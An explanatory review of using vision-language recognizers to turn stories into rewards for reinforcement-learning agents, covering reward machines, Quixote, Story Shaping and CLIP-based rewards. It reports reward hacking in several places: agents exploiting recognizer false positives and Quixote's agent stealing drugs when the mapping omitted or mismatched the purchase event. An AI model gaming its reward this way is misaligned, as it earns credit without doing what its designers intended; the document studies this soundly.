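# Vision-language event recognizers in place of hand-built story-to-state mappings

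## What a story-to-state mapping does and what could replace it

A story-to-state mapping is a rule that matches an artificial agent's situations or actions to events in a story. Researchers need one when they want an agent to behave as people do in stories. For example, a story about a trip to the pharmacy might say that a woman "waits in line, pays and leaves". An agent that controls a character in a simulated shop instead receives a grid of pixels, or a pair of coordinates such as (4, 7), with no label that reads "paying". In early systems, a programmer wrote the mapping by hand. A vision-language model might supply it instead. Such a model is trained on images and text, and can score how well the two match or answer questions about an image.

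### Why a story yields no reward by itself

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in a state *s* of its world and takes an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* and returns a number, the reward *r*. The agent's policy, π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵏ *r*ₜ₊ₖ], where the factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less.

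*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to program the function that gives an agent its rewards, and that this function takes states and actions as input. A sentence such as "she pays" is neither a state nor an action, so it earns no reward until someone has specified which states or actions count as paying. In a grid world, the rule might be that the character stands on square (4, 7) and the money in her inventory has just fallen by the price of the tablets. The programmer has to rewrite that rule if the counter moves or a camera image replaces the inventory.

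### The labelling function and the reward machine

Research on reward machines has a precise name for the part that the programmer writes. Let *P* be a set of propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment. For the pharmacy three will do: *queue* ("she is standing in line"), *pay* ("she is paying") and *out* ("she is outside the shop"). A labelling function

L: S → 2ᴾ

takes a state and returns the propositions that hold in it. The symbol 2ᴾ stands for the set of all subsets of *P*, so with three propositions there are eight possible answers, from the empty set to all three at once. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) describes L as the link between the low-level world in which the agent learns to act and the high-level symbols that describe its task. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a slightly wider version that reads the old state, the action and the new state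 together. The wider version suits paying rather well, since paying is a change and not a condition one can be in.

The reward machine sits on top of this. It is a finite-state machine with a starting state, a rule for moving between its states according to what L returns, and a rule for the reward each move brings. For the pharmacy story, with a character who starts inside the shop, it could look like this:

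| State of the machine | L returns | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing done yet | {queue} | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: has waited | {pay} | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂: has paid | {out} | end | 1 |
| u₀ or u₁ | {out} | end | 0 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state. For example, if a customer pushes to the counter and pays first, the machine stays in u₀.

Suppose a picture shows the woman on the pavement with a box of tablets in her hand. The picture is worth 1 if the machine is in u₂, but nothing if it is in u₁, because in that case she has walked out without paying. The picture alone can't show which case applies, since the difference lies in what happened earlier. The recognizer detects the present event, and the machine's state records the relevant past ones. The agent needs both when it acts, so its policy takes the world state and the machine state together as input.

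*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives a traffic example of the same point. A car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection when it travels on an ordinary road and must not stop at all on a priority road, and it earns its reward only if it reaches its destination having followed both rules. A photograph taken at the destination would not show whether it had followed them. Without memory, an agent might also repeat a rewarding event, such as entering a building, forever. For this reason, the Quixote system in *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), in which story events are matched to agent actions by hand or by word similarity, keeps track of the agent's place in the plot.

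A reward machine can track only the information in the labels that L outputs. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states the condition formally: the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If L had a proposition for "at the counter" but none for paying, a woman who pays and a woman who asks the way to the station would produce identical labels, and no machine could tell them apart. A reward machine also has finitely many states, so it cannot count without bound. It therefore cannot represent a rule such as "serve exactly as many customers as came in" if there is no limit on the number of customers. It can easily represent ordinary stories, which have a handful of events in some order.

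### Two kinds of recognizer

From here on, "recognizer" means a vision-language model that replaces L. It takes the agent's observations as input and determines whether a described event occurs in them.

One kind measures similarity. CLIP, the model most often used for this, contains a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network that does the same for a text. Training on images with captions pushes the embeddings of a matching pair towards the same direction and those of a mismatched pair apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the cosine of the angle between the two as the reward:

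R(s) = (T · I) / (‖T‖ ‖I‖)

Here T is the embedding of the task description, for instance "a humanoid robot kneeling", and I is the embedding of the rendered picture of state *s*. The number is higher when the picture fits the sentence better. The paper also tests a correction that uses a second sentence for the neutral scene, "a humanoid robot", and removes part of what is in the picture but unrelated to the difference between the two sentences. The user sets how much to remove.

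Rocamonde and colleagues gave the score directly to the agent, which could then raise it gradually. A reward machine cannot use a score of 0.27. It requires *pay* to be either true or false, so someone must choose a decision threshold, the score above which the event counts as having happened.

The other kind of recognizer answers questions. The user supplies one or more frames and a question such as "Is the woman paying at the counter?", and the model generates a reply. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) ask one such question for each proposition. A model that accepts a sequence of frames is a video-language model, which should help with events like handing over money that may not be clear from a single frame. The threshold is harder to spot here. It may be how probable "yes" has to be before the user accepts it, or it may depend on the wording, since "is she paying?" and "has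 she clearly handed over money?" require different amounts of evidence.

### How to count a recognizer's mistakes

Suppose a recognizer watches 1,000 moments in the shop, and the woman is really paying in 20 of them. The counts are invented for illustration:

| | Reports "paying" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is paying | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| She is not paying | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The true positive rate is the share of real occurrences that the recognizer reports, 18 of 20 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of moments without the event at which the recognizer reports it anyway, 49 of 980 or 5%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 18 of 67 or about 27%. Precision is low because paying is rare, so even a low false positive rate over the many moments without it produces more false reports than correct ones.

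Raising the threshold reduces false reports but misses more real moments. If the recognizer now reports 12 of the 20 real moments and only 5 of the 980 others, precision rises to about 71% and the true positive rate falls to 60%.

False positives are worse than they look in the table, because the reward machine stays in the new state after an error. Suppose the woman stands in line for 20 moments with the machine in u₁, and errors are independent. At a false positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false "paying" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That error moves the machine to u₂, and she can then walk out with the tablets without paying and collect the full reward. With the higher threshold, the chance drops to roughly 10%.

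A recognizer's errors are not independent in practice, and an agent in training does not behave like a typical shopper. If the recognizer classifies leaning over the counter at a certain angle as paying, the agent has an incentive to lean that way. This is reward hacking, which means earning high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A false positive rate measured on ordinary footage may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate after the agent has trained for a million steps.

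### Two answers

The argument for replacing the hand-built mapping with a recognizer is that the programmer's rule is too narrow. It identifies paying by square (4, 7), which has nothing to do with paying in general. A model trained on enormous numbers of captioned images has presumably processed examples of paying in supermarkets, at market stalls and in cartoons, and can apply that knowledge to a new environment given a one-sentence description. *Intent-Based Reward Inference for Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* claims this advantage for its own method, in which a vision-language model interprets goals written in plain language and the environment need not provide explicit rewards.

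Rocamonde and colleagues tested the idea by training a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each specified by a short prompt. It reached a 100% success rate on five of them, including the splits and the lotus position, which is hard to write as a formula over joint angles. Model size mattered a great deal. The robot never learned to kneel with the three smaller CLIP models they tested, but it succeeded every time with the largest. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, likewise found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents. Vision-language models have improved a good deal since both papers came out in 2023, so on this view today's remaining failures are a poor guide to what a recognizer will miss in a few years.

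The opposing answer is that the manual work moves elsewhere, into training data, prompts, thresholds and blind spots that nobody notices. The humanoid experiments also support this answer. The kneeling task succeeded 36% of the time in the simulator's original rendering, 91% after the experimenters gave the robot and the background more realistic colours, and 100% after they repositioned the camera. They also could not train an agent to drive a toy car up a hill until they gave the car and the hill realistic textures. Somebody had to know that these changes were needed and make them separately for each environment, even though they are not story-to-state mappings.

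Of the three poses that did not fully work, "hands on hips" reached 64% success, while "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" never succeeded. A robot with round feet may be physically unable to stand on one leg. The experimenters think the two arm poses more likely fell short because CLIP could not tell them from plain standing, and further work on the prompts brought no major gain. They knew about the failures because a person watched 100 recorded attempts per task. A programmer can read the rule about square (4, 7) and see that it misses customers who pay by phone, but a recognizer's score does not show that it confuses crossed arms with standing.

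Under both answers, a recognizer requires some choices and saves some work. They differ on how much work those choices add up to across environments. If a prompt for "paying" works in every shop once someone has found it, the first answer is right for practical purposes, and a few hours of tuning would matter little. If each new environment needs its own textures, camera, threshold and labelled test footage, the programmer is still doing the same job with different tools. The humanoid results cannot settle this, since they cover static poses in one simulator, with the raw score as reward and no sequence of events to follow.

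### Whether a combined system exists

The direct test would be to train an agent from stories through a visual recognizer. Searches of research papers and the web found no such system, but they did not cover work on films, picture books or news, where one may exist. Some of the work that a search for stories and reinforcement learning returns has a different aim. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) rewards a language model for writing better stories, not for acting as stories describe.

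Among story-based methods, *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a vision-language recognizer. Its agents play games that describe each situation in text. The system turns an example story into a set of triples such as (You, DRINK, coffee). During play, a language model answers questions about the game's text, such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and the system builds a second set of triples from those answers and the agent's actions. The agent earns a fixed bonus for each newly added triple that also appears in the story's set. A learned model therefore helps determine the reward, but it reads prose in which the game's author has already described the state of the world. Producing that description is a large part of what a visual recognizer would have to do. Story Shaping also deliberately discards the order of events and leaves the agent to discover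 by trial which orders are possible. In the pharmacy, paying before waiting would earn the same bonus as the polite sequence.

Pictures have been used in work on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, trained classifiers on written descriptions from the strip. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, added 819 of the drawings. Their image-only classifiers correctly labelled the behaviour in about 70% and 72% of held-out panels as acceptable or unacceptable, almost the same accuracy as classifiers that read the panels' captions. This gives some support to the idea that a picture can carry a story's moral. But the classifiers label only acceptability and don't identify which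 event is taking place, and no agent learned from them.

In vision research, *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (2018) did train agents on rewards from learned visual detectors. People's narration of the demonstrations described goals, meaning how objects should end up arranged, and had no plot to track.

The evidence comes from two separate kinds of work. Work on agents trained from stories with other mappings can show how much a wrong match between event and action distorts behaviour. Work on recognizers that judge other written tasks can show how often a model reports an event correctly, and how many labels and adjustments that took. One cannot simply multiply the two results, because a recognizer's error rate depends on the images it is shown, and in a combined system the agent's actions would determine those images.

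## Quixote: a mapping written by hand, and what happened when it was imperfect

Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl built Quixote at the Georgia Institute of Technology to turn a collection of stories about one task into a reward function for an agent. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) suggests that a machine that could understand a culture's stories might learn that culture's unstated values. The experiments were much smaller in scope and took place in two simulated worlds, Pharmacy World and Robbery World. In both, the agent's behaviour depended on how well a person or program had matched the story events to its actions.

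### From stories to a tree

For Robbery World, Harrison and Riedl used 60 stories about a bank robbery, written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had to write about two characters, John the robber and Sally the teller, in simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. The one-verb rule makes the later matching easier, since a sentence with one verb usually describes one event. Riedl told the radio programme Science Friday that the stories Quixote received at this stage were "really kind of procedures".

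The software first groups sentences with similar meanings. Each group becomes one story event, and the software discards sentences that fit no group. It then infers from the stories which events come before others and which alternatives never occur together. The result is a cleaned collection of event sequences. The 60 robbery stories yielded about 350,000 sequences, most of which differed only in the order of events.

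A trajectory tree stores the sequences so that the agent can track its position in them. The program adds the first sequence as a chain of nodes, one per event. For each later sequence, it starts again at the top and looks for each event in turn among the branches below its current node. It moves to the event if it is there and otherwise adds a new branch. For example, the stories "leave house, go to bank, withdraw money" and "leave house, go to bank, go to doctor" share their first two nodes and branch at the third.

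A node therefore represents everything that has happened so far and serves the same purpose as a reward machine's state. Unlike paths through a reward machine, the tree's branches never rejoin, so withdrawing money before seeing the doctor leads to a different node than withdrawing it afterwards, even if nothing later in the story depends on the order. The agent's position in the tree becomes part of its state, so the learning problem grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

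### What the programmer supplied in Pharmacy World

Pharmacy World is a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind, which it can buy only with money and a prescription. It can ask for money and drugs properly or steal them. Medical examinations fail a quarter of the time, so the experimenters also put weak drugs on sale without a prescription. This lets an agent with two failed examinations finish without stealing.

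Harrison and Riedl, now working with Siddhartha Banerjee, wrote the 213 stories for this world themselves instead of collecting them from crowd workers. The stories make a tree of 827 nodes. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), an earlier account of the same experiment, describes how they generated all 213 stories from a single diagram they drew. It shows 13 events, with arrows for their order and dashed lines between events that exclude each other.

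They then wrote the story-to-state mapping by hand, matching the tree's events to the agent's actions. This was probably quick, because the 827 nodes repeat the same 13 events and the world has ready-made actions such as Get Examined. But the match was not quite one to one. The diagram contains the events "get prescription" and "don't get prescription", but the agent has no action for either, since which one happens depends on the outcome of the examination. They attached the reward to that outcome. The diagram also has a hospital where the world has a clinic, but they had built both and could easily match the two.

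Each move to a new node in the tree earns a reward of 10 multiplied by the event's importance, which is the share of stories that contain it. An event in half the stories would earn 5. Any other action earns −1. Harrison and Riedl chose 10 because it produced acceptable behaviour, and they thought the number was probably specific to Pharmacy World. The importance weights there reflect how many of the diagram's possible sequences include an event. They would be more informative if they came from crowdsourced stories, because they would then reflect how many people thought the event worth mentioning.

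The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α · ( *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) )

The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the next state. The expression in parentheses is the gap between the old estimate and the new one based on the latest step. The experimenters set α to 0.5, so each step closes half the gap, and γ to 1, so a reward counts the same however late it arrives. At first the agent chose a random action 80% of the time, and this share fell slowly over 200,000 episodes.

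With the hand-written mapping intact, the agent learned to behave like the characters in the stories. It went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money at the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic's examination failed, it tried the doctor after visiting the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

In a user study, 83 people compared recordings of Quixote's agent with those of two others and judged which looked more humanlike. They preferred Quixote's agent in 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent that had been rewarded only for getting home with drugs, and preferred that agent in 20. The other agent followed a route assembled from the choices of three human players, and people preferred it to Quixote's agent by 42 to 14, with 35 ties. These judgements are rather noisy. When the first examination succeeded, these two agents behaved identically, yet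 people still picked one as more humanlike in 12 of 33 comparisons. When an examination failed, the human players kept trying for a prescription before they turned to anything else, whereas Quixote's agent went to the bank in between because that was more efficient.

### When an event is missing

Harrison and Riedl then damaged the mapping on purpose. In the first test, they deleted single events from the tree, as if nothing in the agent's world had matched them, and retrained the agent. Most deletions did no harm, but the agent stole when Withdraw Money, Buy Strong Drugs or Buy Weak Drugs was missing.

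Most gaps in the mapping are harmless because the environment still requires the missing step. An agent that earns no reward for going to the bank still has to go there before it can withdraw money. But the agent can get both money and drugs either honestly or by stealing, and the honest way takes an extra step because the agent has to ask first. Without the reward for buying, asking and buying incur a total penalty of 2, while stealing incurs a penalty of 1, so an agent that maximizes reward steals the drugs.

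Riedl acknowledged this limit in a comment quoted in a forum post about the work, saying that Quixote has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after training on the stories. In Pharmacy World, that preference came from the reward for buying, and theft carried no penalty beyond the ordinary step penalty.

The deletion of Buy Weak Drugs is the most worrying of the three because its effect should be rare and therefore easy to miss. An agent with a prescription still earns a reward for buying the strong drugs, so the fault matters only when both examinations fail. If failures are independent, this happens in about one run in sixteen (0.25²). A person who watched ten runs would have a roughly even chance of seeing no theft.

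These results affect how a visual recognizer should be judged. The agent would probably still behave well if the recognizer never reported "go to bank", but it would steal if the recognizer never reported "buy". Average accuracy over all the events in a story would hide this difference. The events that matter most are those with a quicker alternative that people disapprove of. Deletion is an extreme case, though, and a recognizer that reported nine purchases in ten would leave much of the reward for buying in place.

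### When one event matches two actions

The second test replaced the hand-written mapping with an automatic one. It used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. The program averaged the lists for the words in a story event, did the same for each action's description, and computed the cosine between the two averages. If the cosine was above a threshold, the event and the action counted as a match. The researchers tried several thresholds.

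The authors also wrote the descriptions of the agent's actions by hand, because none existed. This still saves some work, because one set of descriptions can serve every story set in the same world, while a mapping has to cover each new story event. But the automatic method only works if someone has already divided the agent's behaviour into named actions. An agent that moves a robot arm by setting joint angles, for example, has no "purchase" action to describe.

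Some of the double matches were harmless. "Go To Pharmacy" matched both going inside the pharmacy and going outside it, but the agent could never do both at the same moment. A double match was also harmless if both actions were socially acceptable. But "Buy Strong Drugs" matched both "Purchase strong drugs" and "Pick Up strong drugs", and picking the drugs up without asking for them first is theft. The averages are close partly because all three phrases contain "strong drugs", and the word that separates buying from stealing is only part of the average.

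A simplified example shows when the agent steals. The numbers are an illustration, not a result from the experiment. Leave out the importance weights, and let the program multiply the base reward of 10 by its confidence in each match, *c*₁ for purchasing and *c*₂ for picking up. Buying takes an unrewarded request, which costs 1, and then earns 10*c*₁. Theft earns 10*c*₂ straight away. The agent buys only if

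10*c*₁ − 1 > 10*c*₂, or in other words 10(*c*₁ − *c*₂) > 1

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the left side is 2 and the agent buys. With 0.85 and 0.80, the left side is 0.5 and the agent steals, even though the program correctly ranks purchasing as the better match.

If every match above the threshold counts in full, both confidences are effectively 1, and theft wins by one point whatever the base reward is. The confidence weighting that Harrison and Riedl suggest as a remedy can change that result. With weighting, a larger base reward also helps. If it were 100 instead of 10, a confidence gap of just over 0.01 would be enough to make theft lose. But if the program rates theft as the better match, a larger base reward increases theft's advantage.

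Harrison and Riedl concluded that events with an unacceptable alternative need precisely tuned rewards. Whoever tunes them must know in advance that theft is possible and which event it could be mistaken for, so in effect that person still has to write the most delicate part of the mapping. A camera would not remove the problem, since the agent ends up holding the same box of tablets whether it buys or steals them.

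### Choosing a threshold in Robbery World

Robbery World gives a clearer picture of what the threshold does. It has 97 possible actions, spread over John, Sally and the police, and one policy chooses for all of them. The matching method was slightly different from the one in Pharmacy World. For a story event *E* made up of *n* crowdsourced sentences, and an action with description *A*, Harrison and Riedl computed

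sim(*E*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*e*, *A*)

where *e* runs over the *n* sentences. They weighted each reward by this similarity. If an event matched no action, the program removed it from every story, and many stories then became identical.

They first trained without any stories. When the only goal was to end the scenario, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the goal was for John to leave with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register himself, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. With the stories and a mapping made by hand, the characters acted out a recognizable robbery. The automatic mapping gave three different results:

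| Threshold | Stories left | Nodes in the tree | What the characters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Nearly the same as with the hand-made mapping |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally his gun and earns credit for unrelated events |

With the threshold at 0.8, the program failed to match the police's actions to the events that mention them, so those events dropped out. At 0.7, it still missed the arrival of the police and Sally taking money from the register, but the agent learned both anyway, much as the agent in Pharmacy World would still go to the bank. At 0.6, the program rewarded an action for matching "John sees Sally", even though that event corresponds to no action in this world.

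All three policies passed the experimenters' formal test, which counted a policy as consistent if the sequence of story events it completed appeared in the collection of stories. But the mapping determines which events count as completed. At 0.6, it recorded "John sees Sally" when John showed his gun, and the policy passed because the recorded sequence matched a story. Harrison and Riedl noticed the error because they read the list of actions. If a system uses one recognizer both to reward the agent and to evaluate it, the evaluation will miss the recognizer's errors in the same way.

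The researchers also had the hand-made mapping to compare against. Without it, a user would have had to tell from the behaviour alone that 0.7 was better than 0.6 or 0.8. The paper gives no rule for choosing this number in a new world.

### Story Shaping

Quixote learns from a collection of stories and follows them event by event. Story Shaping, a later system from the same university, needs only one story and checks only which of the story's facts the agent has made true. Peng and colleagues list this as an advantage over the earlier method, which needed dozens of examples.

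The system compares two knowledge graphs, the sets of facts such as (You, DRINK, coffee) that it draws from the story and from the game's text. A separate language model builds each of them. The reward at each step is

*r′* = *r* + *w*₁ · *n* · ρ + *w*₂ · *e*

where *r* is the game's own score, *n* is the number of new facts in the game's graph that also appear in the story's graph, ρ is the bonus for each of them, and *e* rewards the agent for discovering facts it has never recorded before. The experimenters choose the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂.

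A missed match does less harm here than in Quixote because the agent's total reward still includes the game's score. An agent that gets no credit for one story event still has a reason to finish the task, so the system can also cope with stories that don't fit the game. When Peng and colleagues used stories written by ChatGPT, one story included advice to look at a shop directory, which the game did not contain. The agent got no credit for that step but still bought the clothes.

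The main test used three games about everyday tasks, each with a short story written by a person. Agents with and without the story won equally often, in 95% to 100% of runs, but they went about it differently:

| Game | Steps to win, with story | Steps to win, without | Commonsense points, with story | Commonsense points, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 (get to work) | 16.3 | 7.3 | 3.9 of 4 | 0.4 |
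| Shopping (buy clothes) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 of 4 | 0.9 |
| See Doctor (get medicine) | 19.2 | 14.3 | 6.7 of 8 | 0.7 |

The commonsense points are useful, but they measure only whether the agent did what its story described. In 9:05, the experimenters awarded two points for using the shower and two for eating a Pop-Tart, and the story given to the agent mentions a Pop-Tart breakfast followed by a shower. An agent could earn these points and still leave for work without getting dressed.

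As a more independent check, thirty participants read pairs of game transcripts and chose the one that showed more common sense. In 9:05, 64% preferred the agent with the story and 9% the one without, and the figures for Shopping were similar. In See Doctor, the split was 54% to 23%, which was not statistically significant. Each pair had as few as ten readers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but more readers preferred the agent with the story in all three games.

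None of this repeats the test that Quixote failed. In Peng and colleagues' Shopping transcripts, the agent without a story also pays the staff before it takes the clothes. Paying seems to have been part of the quickest way to win, so the mapping was not needed to make the agent pay. A shop where the agent could take the clothes without paying would have been a harder test.

The system also needs no visual step in these games, because their text already describes the world. The agent's actions are short text commands such as "drink coffee", close to the wording of a story event, and the game's reply shows whether the command worked. With camera images, a recognizer would have to find the cup, judge what is in it, and tell from several frames whether the character drank from the cup or only lifted it.

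## Scoring play against a written walkthrough by similarity

Quixote's automatic mapping computed the cosine similarity between two pieces of text. The same measure works between a text and a picture, and in 2023 Rocamonde and colleagues used it as the only reward for their simulated humanoid. The humanoid learned five of eight poses, which made a good early case for replacing hand-written rewards.

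The researchers also compared CLIP's scores with pictures that a person had labelled as showing the pose or not. From the correlation ρ between scores and labels they computed a distance

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 if the two are unrelated. For the kneeling task, D fell smoothly as the CLIP models grew. Success in training jumped instead, since only the largest model taught the robot to kneel. Someone with only the labelled pictures could have seen that the bigger models were better, but not which of them would be good enough.

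The paper also gives a formula for its correction with a neutral sentence. Let **s**, **g** and **b** be the embeddings of the picture, the goal sentence and the neutral sentence, each scaled to length 1, and let proj(**s**) be the point nearest to **s** on the line through **b** and **g**. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(**s**) + (1 − α) · **s** − **g**‖²

With α = 0 this is the plain cosine, because ‖**s** − **g**‖² = 2 − 2 **s** · **g**. With α = 1 it depends only on the position along the line. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme. For the toy car on its hill, the reward rose steadily towards the top only when the experimenters combined this correction with realistic textures.

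A kneeling robot holds one pose, whereas a character in a story does one thing after another.

### A walkthrough and a pointer

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested similarity rewards on tasks with many steps. They used an expert's walkthrough, a list of written instructions for getting through a game. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, ropes and locked doors, they wrote 97 instructions, including "jump over the skull" and "jump to grab the key". A walkthrough describes how to win rather than how people behave, but like a story it is a sequence of described events, so the matching problem is much the same.

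A pointer marks the current sentence of the walkthrough. At each step, the recognizer computes the cosine similarity between that sentence and the agent's recent play. The agent receives a scaled version of this similarity on top of the game's own reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The pointer works like a reward machine whose states form a single line, except that it advances once the similarity rewards for the current sentence add up to 2.0, without a decision that the event has happened. Play that earns a similarity reward of 0.25 at every step would advance the pointer in eight steps, whether or not the agent has jumped over the skull.

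The researchers adapted two earlier designs. Pixl2R reads only the latest frame, while ELLM- reads several frames and compares the change between them with the sentence. The original ELLM did well in a survival game, but its developers gave it the game's internal state and a set of ready-made actions. Huang and colleagues report that without those, it did no better than agents rewarded only for exploring.

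Besides Montezuma's Revenge, the experiments used Minigrid and Crafter. In Minigrid's "Go to seq" task, the agent must touch at least three objects in the right order across a grid of nine rooms. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the walkthrough led to mining a diamond.

All three games look quite unlike photographs, so the recognizers needed further training on matching pairs of play and text. Training used 80,000 pairs for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. For Crafter, trained expert agents played the game, and the researchers used the game engine's internal information to attach the right instruction to each piece of play, which is the job of a labelling function. In Minigrid, a search-based planner produced the play and the task supplied the text, and in Montezuma's Revenge people matched the two by hand. The recognizer therefore replaced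 the mapping during play, but its training data came from an existing mapping. This would save work if the trained recognizer could work in a game without such labels, but here each game had its own training data.

The choice of base model also mattered. In the ELLM- design, CLIP's precision on held-out pairs was 0.98 in Crafter and 0.73 in Minigrid, while X-CLIP's was 0.21 and 0.17, even though X-CLIP learned from captioned videos and might be expected to do better on events that unfold over time. The researchers suspected that the cartoonish graphics caused X-CLIP's low precision, and they used CLIP for all the agents.

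### Pairs that should have scored low

Before training any agents, they altered matching pairs of play and text so that the play no longer fulfilled the text. They reversed the frames or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two pairs into one longer pair, then swapped the order of the two halves in either the play or the text, or removed one half. The score should have dropped to the level of a mismatched pair each time, but it stayed high in all three games, even though the recognizers' training had included similar altered pairs as examples of what not to match.

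This is a serious weakness for a story. "She waits in line, then pays" and "she pays, then waits in line" contain the same words, and a film of someone putting a box back on the shelf looks roughly like a film of someone taking it, played backwards. The pointer enforces order between sentences but not within one. An author could split the story into smaller sentences until each contains a single event, as the crowd workers did for Quixote, but that is more hand work, and it doesn't help with the reversed frames.

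### What the agents learned

The comparison was with DEIR, a reward for reaching unfamiliar observations that uses no text at all. The score combines the agent's success rates *s*ₖ on the *N* instructions,

score = exp( (1/*N*) Σ ln(1 + *s*ₖ) ) − 1

and favours agents that do many steps reliably over those that do a few perfectly. Scores are comparable only within a game.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
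|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Huang and colleagues stress that the recognizers scored lower than DEIR, but the comparison with unaided agents in the first row is more informative. Unaided agents outscored agents with a recognizer in all three games, though by a tiny margin in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, adding a recognizer to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 30.9 or less.

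Maps of where the agents collected their rewards show part of the reason. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents earned similarity reward over large areas of the room, and even for falling off cliffs. In the other two games, where the view changes as the agent moves, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent reached the instruction's goal, and found that many rewards came too early. In Minigrid, the recognizer also missed many cases in which the agent did reach the goal, probably because CLIP's training data included few pictures made of plain coloured shapes.

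The walkthrough, as well as the recognizer, contributed to the loss in Crafter. It is a fixed sequence with no instruction for a zombie attack, and the researchers found that it hindered the agent. Stories have the same gap, since they seldom describe how to respond to events that are not in them.

These results were unexpected given the test on held-out pairs, where the Crafter recognizer reached a precision of 0.98. The researchers attribute the difference to the held-out pairs coming from expert play, since a learning agent does things no expert does. The 0.98 should also be treated with caution because the same table gives a recall (true positive rate) of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.85. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be about 0.98 here. Perhaps the figures are averages of different kinds. Even so, the agent's results were far worse than any of these figures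 would suggest.

### Whether false reports do more harm than misses

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives damage learning more than false negatives do. To test them separately, they replaced the recognizer with an artificial one that knew the true state of the game, then added errors. One version failed to reward *x*% of the places it should have rewarded. The other rewarded all of those places but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 in wrong places covering *x*% of the map. The second version hurt the agents more. But the map has far more wrong places than right ones, so the same percentage meant many more false rewards than missing ones. This imbalance is realistic, since story events are also rare, but it means the experiment doesn't show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

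A second experiment covered three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and used another exploration reward, RND. It measured how often agents reached the exit and how quickly they learned to reach it, with speed taken as the area under the learning curve (larger means faster).

| Added to the game's own reward | Reached the exit | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | none |
| RND | 100% | 0.550 |
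| Perfect walkthrough reward | 100% | 0.287 |
| RND and perfect walkthrough reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| RND and walkthrough reward that also pays near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| RND and walkthrough reward that ignores order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The agents in the last row walked left to the door to get the reward for the final instruction, then stayed there without the key that opens it. Completing every step would have earned them the maximum reward, but they rarely learned this.

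The researchers treat the row with RND alone as a recognizer that misses every event, and because it beats both faulty rewards, they conclude that misses are the less harmful error. This conclusion holds if the aim is to get out of the room. But the agents with RND alone learned so fast partly because they jumped straight to a rope, skipping the ladder and conveyor belt steps in the walkthrough. An agent meant to behave as people do in a story fails if it skips those steps.

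There is also a theoretical argument, which treats the recognizer's reward as an estimate *h*(*s*) of *V\**(*s*), the most that an agent can still earn from the game itself starting in state *s*. The agent falls short of the best possible performance by an amount that depends partly on *h*, and the part that depends on *h* is at most the sum of two terms. The first grows when *h* is too low along the best route, and the second grows when *h* is too high along the route the agent takes. If *h* never overestimates, the second term is at most zero and can be ignored. A single overestimate breaks this condition and can draw the agent towards other states where *h* is too high, so the error may compound.

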